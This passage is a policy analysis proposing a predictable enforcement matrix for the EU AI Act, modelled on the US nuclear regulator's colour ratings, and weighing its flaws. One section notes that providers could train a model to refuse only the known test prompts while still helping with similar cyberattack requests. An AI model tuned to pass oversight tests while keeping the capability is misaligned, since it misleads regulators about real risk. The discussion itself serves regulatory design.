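Suppose a provider that has signed the Code sells a systemic-risk model and has sent three incident reports late in the past year. The AI Office evaluates the model, and 6 of 40 attempts to get help with a cyberattack succeed despite the safeguards. The late reports are White and the 15% success rate is Yellow, so the provider enters column 3.

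| | Invented rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | The provider must explain the cause | The Commission may fine, if the delay was undue; it probably cannot request a compliance measure |
| Poor evaluation | The provider must agree on a remedy and take a new test | The Commission may require mitigation, if its concern is serious and substantiated |
| Officials want to do less | They must publish a reason | They can simply not act |
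| Officials want to do more | They must publish a reason | They may request a restriction, if it is proportionate |
| Way out | Pass the new test | Whatever the Commission writes into its request |

The invented rule helps both the provider and the AI Office. The provider can work out in advance what would follow from a bad result and how to recover. If an American company complained of unfair treatment, the office could show that a French or Chinese company with the same results would be in the same column. The office's staff would also spend less time debating whether to respond at all.

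Political pressure would remain, though. The NRC relaxed its own thresholds under such pressure in May 2026, and companies that can no longer lobby over individual cases have more reason to lobby over the contents of the table.

#### One late report too many

A fourth late report would turn the provider's White result Yellow. This would be its second Yellow, which would move it to column 4 and require it to restrict its model. It would be absurd for sending a report a day late to have the same effect as failing a second evaluation.

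The NRC can mostly avoid this problem because its colours for broken equipment are based on an estimate of the added risk of core damage. Nobody can yet estimate how much the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack rises when 15% of attempts get past a model's safeguards. Without such an estimate, the thresholds are guesses, and adding the colours together makes little sense.

Even the evaluation result is less certain than its colour suggests. With 6 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to about 30%, so the provider might belong in White. With 60 successes in 400 attempts, it would run from about 12% to 19%, and a Yellow rating would be much easier to defend. A fair matrix would therefore have to fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold, and larger tests cost more.

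#### What a provider could game

Counting late reports is a flawed measure because a company that never reports anything has no late reports. It would be Green, while a more honest competitor that reported ten incidents, one of them late, would be White. The NRC's indicator for unplanned shutdowns is much harder to cheat because a power station cannot stop supplying electricity without anyone noticing.

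A better indicator would count incidents that outsiders revealed before the provider reported them. That would reward a company for finding its own problems first, as the NRC now does with White findings. It would still miss incidents that no outsider discovered, so the AI Office would need to inspect internal logs occasionally.

Providers could also tune their safeguards to the test. If they knew that evaluators would try a certain kind of cyberattack and that the limit was 10%, they could train the model to refuse those requests but not similar ones. The office can publish its thresholds without publishing its prompts, but it would have to keep writing new prompts.

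A smaller problem is that the same failure could be counted twice. Poor monitoring might cause a provider both to report incidents late and to do badly in an evaluation. Under the NRC's rule, an indicator and a finding with the same underlying cause should not both count. Applying such a rule to AI would again need judgement about causes, and each exception makes the matrix a little less predictable.

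#### Few models, and they change quickly

The NRC has about a hundred reactors to compare, all variations on two basic designs, and it has run the process since 2000. That gives it more than 2,000 reactor-years of results. The AI Office has a few companies and perhaps tens of systemic-risk models, which people use for very different things. It would have to set its first thresholds largely by expert opinion and expect to get some wrong.

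Timing is an even bigger difficulty, because a leading AI company may release several models in the year that the NRC's shutdown indicator covers. If the column were assigned to a model, a provider could escape it by retiring that model and selling the next one.

Assigning the column to the provider would make more sense, because weak monitoring or a habit of late reporting usually carries over from one model to the next. The AI Office could then use the column to decide how often to evaluate the provider's models, which the Act already leaves to the office. A measure under Article 93 would still need reasons specific to the model.

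#### A narrower version

Some triggers, such as a missing training summary or a failure to give evaluators access by the deadline, need no estimate of risk. The Commission could promise in guidelines to formally request publication of any summary still missing 30 days after a reminder, and to open fine proceedings if it was still missing after another 60 days. It could make the same kind of promise for broken commitments, and publish its reasons whenever it made an exception.

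That would fill part of the gap between talks and withdrawal, and companies would have little reason to call it unpredictable. The Commission would still use its judgement on dangerous capabilities, where a number is most likely to be misleading. The drawback is that a small staff would have to handle every paperwork case. To keep these cases from crowding out other work, the guidelines would also need to reserve time for evaluations, for instance by promising at least one a year for each leading provider.
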